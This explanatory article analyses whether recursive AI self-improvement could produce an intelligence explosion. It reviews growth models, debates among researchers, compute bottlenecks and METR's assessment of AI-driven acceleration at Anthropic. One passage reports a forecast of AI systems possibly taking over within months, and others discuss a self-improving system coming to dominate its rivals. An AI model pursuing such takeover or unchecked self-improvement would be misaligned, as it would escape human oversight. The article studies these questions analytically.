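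Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the simple equation, the two responses multiply to 1, so the condition is *r* > 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency added only 0.5% to research effort, *r* would have to be above 2.

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1, because software efficiency, staff and computing for experiments had each roughly tripled every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tenfold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 15 points. With these values, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

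The actual rise seems to be smaller. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that it made them four times as productive. Over the same period, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, so the rise was about 9% a point. A rise of 15% a point would have made the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

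At 9% per point, the product in the condition is about 0.56 instead of 1. With that value, if λ is 1 and a laboratory stopped adding staff and computers, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 35% longer than the one before, nearly the same slowdown as at *r* = 0.7 in the simple equation.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from the engineers' own estimates. It also covers only engineering, which is one part of research effort. Both problems make the feedback look stronger than it is. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models seem to add more to research than older ones, so the latest points may be worth more.

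The result also depends heavily on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8% a point, below the 9% they calculated. But research effort may have grown faster too, because laboratories have begun to use far more computing for AI coding agents, and that would lower *r* again. Their conclusion that feedback isn't yet strong enough is therefore a reasonable central guess, but the data cannot rule out the opposite.

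### Feedback through money, and short spurts

Their paper also describes loops that run through the economy. A more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Some of those chips train the next model, and others run experiments and AI researchers. The strengths of these loops add to that of the software loop, and the total has to exceed 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.56 is too weak alone, but it would be enough if the other loops added more than 0.44.

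Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their calculation, partly because they expect those loops to work more slowly than the software loop. Estimating them would take five more elasticities, including how much economic output rises with AI capability. So the finding that feedback is still too weak applies only to the software loop. The owner of a fixed system can also buy more chips, as with the faster computers discussed earlier.

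Acceleration may also be brief. Suppose half of a model's computation happens in a part that AI can improve and half in a part that it can't. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in the first part, the model would only become twice as efficient. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall until someone found a way to improve the second part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

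Software efficiency could keep accelerating without a similar rise in broader abilities. An AI system might keep getting better at optimising training code while making little progress in work for which it lacks good data. A self-improving system could then far outperform a fixed one in programming but only slightly outperform it in other work.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

In the *r* = 2 case, the 19th doubling takes less than a day and the 51st takes less than a second. In reality, someone or something has to design each improvement, test it and often train a new model. Ord calls the time for one round of this the generation time, and shows that a singularity is impossible unless that time approaches zero.

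If every round takes at least some minimum time, a system can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so the total on that date is finite. Suppose ability starts at 1 and the yearly gain equals the square of current ability. If the gain is continuous, ability reaches infinity after one year. If it comes in yearly rounds, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, growing faster than any exponential but never becoming infinite.

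Ord's theorem gives two conditions for a singularity, and a system has to meet both:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A singularity, meaning unlimited growth in ability within a finite time, requires that infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into that time and that their gains add up without limit. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If rounds take a year, then half a year, then a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and a gain of one unit of ability per round is enough to produce a singularity. If they instead take a year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, and no finite gain per round is large enough to produce one.

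In 1985, Solomonoff described a system whose improvements speed up later ones. He imagined AI researchers that keep Moore's law going and run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This assumes that later doublings need no more work than earlier ones and that factories can produce each new chip as quickly as the researchers can design it.

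Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and gains from rewriting it would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Forethought suggested that efficiency gains could shorten training itself. For example, a thirtyfold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. Generations would then come faster, but a singularity would need such reductions to continue forever.

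A minimum generation time removes the singularity but may barely help a fixed system compete. If each doubling in the *r* = 2 case is one round, and no round can take less than a month, the first eight doublings still take 3.2 years and make the improving system 256 times as efficient. After that, its efficiency doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 every year.

Ord considers a similar sequence plausible for AI. Progress starts exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally levels off as the system approaches a limit. On this account, a researcher who measured growth only during the acceleration could easily predict a singularity that would not happen.

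Even a steadily rising growth rate is not evidence of a singularity. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite on every later date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. A measured *r* above 1 is only partial evidence, and it helps to know how *r* is changing and how much shorter the rounds can get.

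Whether progress accelerates can also depend on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. If a program gains the same number of points each year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Taking the logarithm of a scale doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some other scales are misleading. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it makes none on a set of tasks, even if it is poor at everything else.

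### Losses, delay and rising difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these effects in a model that resembles the spread of a disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In the same way, a small gain in AI capability grows from one round to the next if its reproduction number,

*R* = χ × *a* / σ,

is above 1. Here *a* is how much the gain could raise research productivity, and χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and makes it into the next system. The difficulty term σ is how much harder the gain makes the next improvement.

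Suppose a 10% gain in capability could make research 8% more productive, but only half of this benefit reaches the next system. If the same gain makes further progress 5% harder, *R* is 0.5 × 8/5 = 0.8, and the effect dies out over successive rounds. If a laboratory improved its testing so that three-quarters of the benefit reached the next system, *R* would rise to 1.2 without any change in the model. The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a particular level of intelligence. If all of the benefit reaches the next system (χ = 1), *a* and σ correspond to λ and β in the growth equation, and *R* equals *r*.

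Delay limits how quickly the gains can grow, but it doesn't change whether *R* is above 1. A gain can grow by at most a factor of *R* in the time it takes to reach the next system, however fast the research goes. With *R* = 1.2 and a delay of one year, the limit is 20% a year. Cutting the delay to six months raises the limit to 44%, while hiring more researchers without shortening the delay leaves it at 20%.

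A growing budget can also speed up progress, so AI could advance very quickly even with *R* below 1. It could also advance slowly with *R* just above 1. Burtsev argues that a rising benchmark score therefore can't show whether *R* is above or below 1. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much of each gain carries over and how much harder the next gain is to achieve.

A period of self-amplification can also end by itself. In Burtsev's reference case, the difficulty term doubles by the time a system is halfway to the limit of its research approach. If *R* starts at 2 and the feedback stays equally strong, *R* falls to 1 at the halfway point and keeps falling. The system keeps its earlier gains and its lead over a fixed one, but that lead grows more and more slowly unless a new idea extends the limit.

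The model also covers laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published results and tools. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.1. Measurements from a single laboratory could therefore miss acceleration across the field. Burtsev presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, so they don't show that the AI industry has crossed the threshold.

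## The case for and against a fast takeoff

A system whose improvements speed up later ones might still need decades to change much, so a returns parameter above 1 doesn't settle whether AI will take off fast. People also disagree about what "fast" means. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky predicted a jump, taking weeks or even hours, to a system that could quickly make advances that would take humans decades. Davidson forecast how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. *the ai explosion might never happen* summarises that forecast as a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. An intermediate definition is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months.

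### The gap in Good's argument

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine can design a still better one, so intelligence explodes.

Step 4 needs more support. A machine might design better machines than any human can and still be unable to design one better than itself. Or it might succeed, but with each improvement smaller than the last. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which is that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

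A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy casts doubt on that premise. Chess shows strongly diminishing returns to computing power, and machine design may be similar. The post describes a case in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so it grows barely faster than linearly. If intelligence starts at 2 and time is measured in hours, it rises about 13-fold between hour 1,000 and hour 10,000, compared with tenfold for a straight line.

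Nobody knows whether designing machines resembles chess in this way, and the comparison depends on the scale used, since chess ratings are logarithmic. The post therefore counts against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but doesn't rule one out. Even in the post's pessimistic case, the self-improving machine eventually overtakes any fixed rival.

### An optimiser that can change itself

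Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should differ from earlier kinds of growth. Natural selection built the human brain, brains discovered the scientific method, and science produced the knowledge that engineers use to build bridges. But nobody has used that knowledge to redesign the brain. In his view, technology has grown fairly smoothly because much the same brains produced it throughout. An AI that can rewrite its own way of thinking could use what it discovers to become better at making discoveries, so he thinks past growth is a poor guide to what it would do.

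He also argued that a slow, steady rise would be a coincidence, because only a narrow range of returns would produce one. With such direct feedback, progress would die out if returns were weaker and explode if they were stronger.

The growth equation gives one way to check how narrow that range is. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year and researchers never duplicate one another's work, a thousandfold rise takes between 5 and 50 years when *r* is between about 0.71 and 1.36. Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* was between 0.5 and 2. Over two-fifths of their range gives a rise of that length, so a slow rise wouldn't be much of a coincidence.

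This check assumes that *r* stays constant, which Yudkowsky did not expect. He thought a system might find improvements easily for a long time and then find them hard to come by, or the reverse. Growth would then come in bursts, and we could learn little about the fastest month from an average value of *r*. His argument is a good reason to distrust smooth extrapolations, but it doesn't show that a burst would carry a system from human level to far beyond it.

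### One system or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, accepted that growth might speed up enormously. He had suggested that the world economy, whose growth had already jumped with farming and with industry, could one day double in a week to a month. But he disagreed that a single project could produce such growth alone.

Hanson argued that useful abilities consist mostly of many small pieces of knowledge and many tools. Any one project makes few of these itself and buys or copies the rest. Suppose a laboratory's own work supplies a tenth of the improvements in its systems, and suppliers, academics and rivals supply the rest. If its AI did the laboratory's share instantly, the systems would improve only about 11% faster.

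Yudkowsky replied that a few general methods might replace most of the small pieces. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go within days without studying human games. Hanson answered that Go is one well-defined task, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge a general system needs.

Later developments partly support both sides. One language model can now write code, translate and prove theorems, which suggests that general methods work on more tasks than Hanson expected. But such a model learns from text written by millions of people and runs on chips that take a worldwide industry to make. For one system to get far ahead of everyone else, it would have to do much of that work itself or find improvements that don't need it.

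### Intelligence and its surroundings

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that an intelligence explosion is implausible. In his view, intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and environment, and much of what a person can do depends on language, tools and other people. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not even survive. Improving the brain alone would therefore soon bring little benefit, because its surroundings would limit what it could do.

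Chollet's main evidence was science, which he described as an existing self-improving system. Scientists use their tools to make better tools, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he estimated that progress has been roughly linear, because each field runs out of easy discoveries and coordination gets harder.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution fitted the human brain to life on the savannah, yet the same brain later designed rockets. An intelligence only has to exploit patterns that real tasks share, not suit every possible world. This answers the claim that intelligence can't be general, but not the claim that a system needs information from outside. The latter claim is consistent with the limits on closed systems described earlier.

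Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes a modern version of the dispute. Optimists expect AI to automate its own research first, then generate practice problems and simulated environments, and finally design a learning method that needs as little data as a person does. The early steps suit programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In fields where checking an answer requires a clinical trial or a year of sales, a system can't produce its own evidence as quickly. Chollet's argument is therefore much stronger against a fast takeoff in every field at once than against one in software.

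### Rivals that also improve

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely capable self-improving system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The better system would then arrive in a world where self-improving AI had already sped up research and attracted investment. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

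The main counterexample is the human species. Chimpanzees have little technology, and a fairly small change in brains seems to have led to civilisation. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so an easy improvement could go unmade for a long time. AI companies look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

If Christiano is right, the leading system's realistic opponent is another self-improving system a few months behind. This reduces the leader's advantage, but by how much depends on the speed of progress. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Gradual progress can still produce a dominant system if growth becomes fast enough.

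According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with AI systems possibly taking over within six to twelve months. His argument was always about what comes before the most dramatic changes, so it is compatible with this forecast.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that progress towards understanding intelligence makes further progress harder, which he called the "complexity brake". According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion about current AI, finding that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

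Both sides can accept that further progress gets harder. The growth equation already includes this rising difficulty, and progress still accelerates if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh it. Allen's argument must therefore also assume that better AI won't add that much research effort.

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) defends this second premise. Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but thinks losses along the way will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One loss comes from narrow goals, since an agent can lower a single error score but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. In Lambert's experience, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one) lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. Another loss comes from organisations, because people still decide which projects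 get expensive computing time.

Lambert's third loss is that many agents can't share one job efficiently. He illustrates it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *s* of a project has to happen in sequence and *N* workers divide the rest equally, the project gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If a tenth of the work must be done sequentially (*s* = 0.1), ten agents make the project 5.3 times as fast, a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. Lambert thinks the sequential part will consist largely of the judgement of a few top researchers and the time experiments take. A researcher may be able to direct 3 or 4 agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day.

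The limit applies only while *s* stays the same. If AI took over enough of the researchers' judgement to cut *s* from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 100. The growth model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes more efficient AI, which does more research on the same computers, from more capable AI, which also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Better models might remove Lambert's bottleneck, although running more copies of today's models would not.

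In March 2026 he argued that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. Later that year, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a group that large can work on a single problem, though not how much the last 9,000 agents added.

### Millions of fast researchers

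Many recent arguments for a fast takeoff rely on the number and speed of AI researchers more than on a system rewriting its own mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI becomes as good at AI research as the people who now do it.
2. Companies run enough fast copies to multiply research labour by more than 100,000.
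3. The extra labour speeds up progress at least tenfold.
4. AI therefore makes a decade of progress in algorithms within a year.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Davidson similarly says that perhaps a few dozen top researchers produce the biggest advances today, and that automation could put millions of equally good ones to work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds that models already work about ten times as fast as people and could do so day and night. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one.

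Step 3 allows for a lot of wasted labour. A hundred thousand times as much labour speeds up progress tenfold even if progress grows only as the fifth root of labour (λ = 0.2 in the growth equation). Other writers assume a much higher λ. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, a λ of 1.38.

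The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam replies in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that experiments with large groups of agents show much weaker returns. He thinks extra agents help a group finish sooner but help it far less with harder problems. In the clearest tests he found, the gains were at best logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents added the same fixed amount. If each tenfold increase added half the original pace of progress, 100,000 times as many researchers would make progress 3.5 times as fast instead of ten.

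Naam admits that the experiments are few and imperfect. They also measure how groups solve set problems, and research is easier to divide among researchers when there are thousands of separate ideas to test. In that case, the argument from numbers depends on whether the researchers have enough computers to test those ideas.

### Experiments need computers

Forethought notes that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point to hardware as a constraint. The number of AI systems doing research can grow as software improves, but the stock of chips stays the same in the short run. How much this limits progress depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments.

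Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing and a company responds by using σ% more computing per researcher, σ is its elasticity. A high value means that one input can easily take the place of the other. With research labour *L*, computing for experiments *K* and equal weights on both, research effort is

(½*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

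This formula doesn't work at σ = 1, where effort is instead the square root of *K* × *L*. The table keeps compute at 1 and increases only labour. The last row gives the condition for progress to keep accelerating in the long run.

| Research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 100,000 | 25,158 | 316 | 2.00 |
| Progress accelerates if | *r* is above 1 | *r* is above 2 | Improvements get easier to find |

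At σ = 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort, because they end up waiting for experiments. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. But then even a human research team of constant size would eventually produce the same acceleration, which seems unlikely given how research has gone so far.

### Two estimates from the same companies

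Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived these conditions and then tried to estimate σ. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they could examine how strongly the companies shifted towards computing.

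One economic model measures computing by raw power and gives σ, the ease with which labour can replace computing, a value of 2.58, which would make replacement easy. A second model from the same paper measures computing by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. This second model gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

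Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models. The data for the first are better. But accounting for the size of the leading AI models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The second estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which the model needs to vary. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

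Both estimates also come from a decade in which computing power per researcher generally rose. A fast takeoff on fixed hardware would give each researcher far less. Even an accurate σ for the past might not apply to companies with 100,000 times as much research labour and the same number of chips.

### Getting more from the same chips

In reply to the computing objection, Davidson argues that better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A one-off gain like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, but AI that kept getting better at predicting from small tests would keep increasing the number of useful experiments.

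He also replies that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, the same algorithms also make the leading models more powerful for a given amount of computing, so the number of experiments a company can run at the frontier stays the same. The saving helps only with experiments that don't have to keep up with the frontier.

Davidson also thinks that a shortage of computing power may slow progress only after software has already improved a great deal. The formula supports this view if σ is just below 1. The ceiling on research effort is 2 times the starting level at σ = 0.5, but 16 times at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. At the higher values, AI could advance very quickly before the shortage mattered much.

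These replies make a short burst of rapid progress plausible, and a burst might be enough for a fast takeoff. They give less support to unlimited acceleration. Computing for experiments is also only one possible shortage. Cunningham and colleagues list others, including data, human labour and computing for training.

### How far the loop falls short

In a September 2026 essay, Naam claimed that the feedback from AI into its own improvement would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He based this partly on internal figures from OpenAI, whose models reached an 80% success rate only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Token use per researcher there also grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. His estimate also accounts for the rising cost of training and of thinking time, and he calls it tentative.

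A rough check with the token figures, separate from his own calculation, gives a gap of similar size. The response of experiments to tokens is

ln 1.6 ÷ ln 124 ≈ 0.10,

so 1% more tokens went with about 0.1% more experiments. If experiments stand for research effort and tokens for software efficiency, the strength of the loop is *r* times this response. It is 0.1 at *r* = 1 and 0.2 at *r* = 2, and it has to exceed 1. The loop would need to be about ten times stronger in the first case and five times stronger in the second.

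However, both stand-ins are poor. Agents may use extra tokens to choose better experiments or analyse them more carefully, which wouldn't increase the number of experiments. Researchers may also have run few extra experiments because they lacked chips, in which case the ratio reflects that shortage rather than the quality of the AI. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of data. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues used, based on engineers' own reports, give a strength of about 0.56, so the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

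Several developments could overturn Naam's claim. In this rough version at *r* = 2, it would fail if a tenfold increase in AI work produced at least 3.2 times as much useful research, but the token figures imply only about 1.25 times. Naam says large groups of agents might also become better at dividing hard problems, or AI might make a conceptual breakthrough that changes the returns altogether. Direct evidence that AI is speeding up a laboratory's progress would also count against his claim. METR, which evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

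### Which arguments affect who wins

Most of the objections concern only speed. If Allen is right, each improvement takes more work, but the system keeps its earlier gains and stays ahead of a fixed rival. If computing is a strict bottleneck, with σ = 0.5, AI can at most double research effort. That rules out an explosion, but the system can still improve and overtake a fixed one. Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times concerns whether progress sustains itself, and he still expects AI to advance very quickly.

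An extreme form of Chollet's argument could change the result itself. If changes to a system didn't improve its performance on its actual tasks unless its surroundings also changed, the system would never make up for the time it spent on them. The losses Lambert describes could have the same effect if they took away more work than the improvements added, though he doesn't claim that they do.

Hanson and Christiano compare a self-improving system with a stronger competitor than a fixed system, namely a field of laboratories that share results. Suppose the self-improving system works in isolation and doubles its ability every year, while the field doubles its own every ten months. If both start level with a fixed system, after five years the isolated system is 32 times as capable as the fixed one and the field is 64 times as capable, and the field's lead keeps growing.

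## Evidence from the AI laboratories

An AI laboratory counts as a self-improving system if the system includes its staff and computers as well as its models, because the models write code and run experiments that help produce the next models. The fixed system for comparison would be a laboratory with the same people, chips and money whose AI tools never improved. No company has run that comparison, so every estimate of how much AI speeds up a laboratory includes a guess about how fast the work would have progressed without that help.

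### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

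METR saw training records, staff numbers, internal surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

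Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the result, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

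### A line that gets steeper

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

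As Brinsa points out, the interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Such an index has no natural unit, so METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Assuming larger gaps in difficulty between the hardest tasks makes recent gains look larger. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

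The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. These models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but they also strongly affect a trend that covers only a year.

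When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow start inflates the ratio. In the example above, if the true earlier pace had been 13 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points a year would be an acceleration of only 1.46.

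### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR reached its guess of 80% largely by ruling out other explanations. It was confident that Anthropic had not been increasing its training compute faster than before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted so long. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

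The interviews give mixed evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and most of METR's reasoning about it is redacted.

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it accounts for much less than 80% of the progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. The table applies the same 80% to METR's lower and higher figures.

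| Pace compared with before | Pace without the added AI help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.14 |

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. His objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, while laboratories also need computing to test ideas. A company whose researchers can suddenly try more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more of it. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

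(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing)<sup>0.45</sup>.

If labour and computing both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

Whether the extra computing should count as AI's contribution depends on the comparison. A history of Anthropic could credit it to AI, because the company might not have bought it without AI to use it. But a laboratory with frozen tools and the same budget could have bought the same chips. Tadepalli's lower share is therefore closer to correct in a comparison on equal resources, provided that Anthropic's research computing grew as he expects.

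New methods can also speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures since 2023. The best explanation was the arrival of models trained to reason at length, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI's data cover the whole industry, so they don't explain what happened at Anthropic after October 2025.

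### Eight times the code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody has audited these figures, which appeared days after the company filed to go public.

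Code is only one input to research. If research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times as much code would double output. If half of that code were unnecessary, useful code would increase only fourfold, and output would rise by 59%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that each researcher's output had more than doubled. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

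Anthropic also gives each new model a piece of training code and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If every model got the same code and budget, this comparison is close to the swap test, because it applies earlier and later improvers to one starting point. It is good evidence that the newer model is better at this task. It is weak evidence about the pace of research as a whole, since a laboratory also has to choose what to train, wait for the results and interpret them.

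In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure measures how much of the work Claude directs, and people might have done that work just as quickly. If Claude finished its 26% instantly but didn't speed up the rest, the laboratory would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

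### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report much larger productivity gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double the figure they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

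METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and its framing, and had cited research showing that people judge such effects badly.

The respondents' answers are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The company would have to value its present AI tools as much as having no AI but having each technical employee do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

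As a rough check, Greenblatt's formula implies that twelve times as much labour with the same computing power would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, nearly double METR's estimate of twofold. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. The most likely reason for the gap is that people reported how much faster they did the tasks that AI helps with most, which are only part of the job.

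### A threshold at two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The company's position on this threshold changed within three months. The September figure in the table comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the last two documents.

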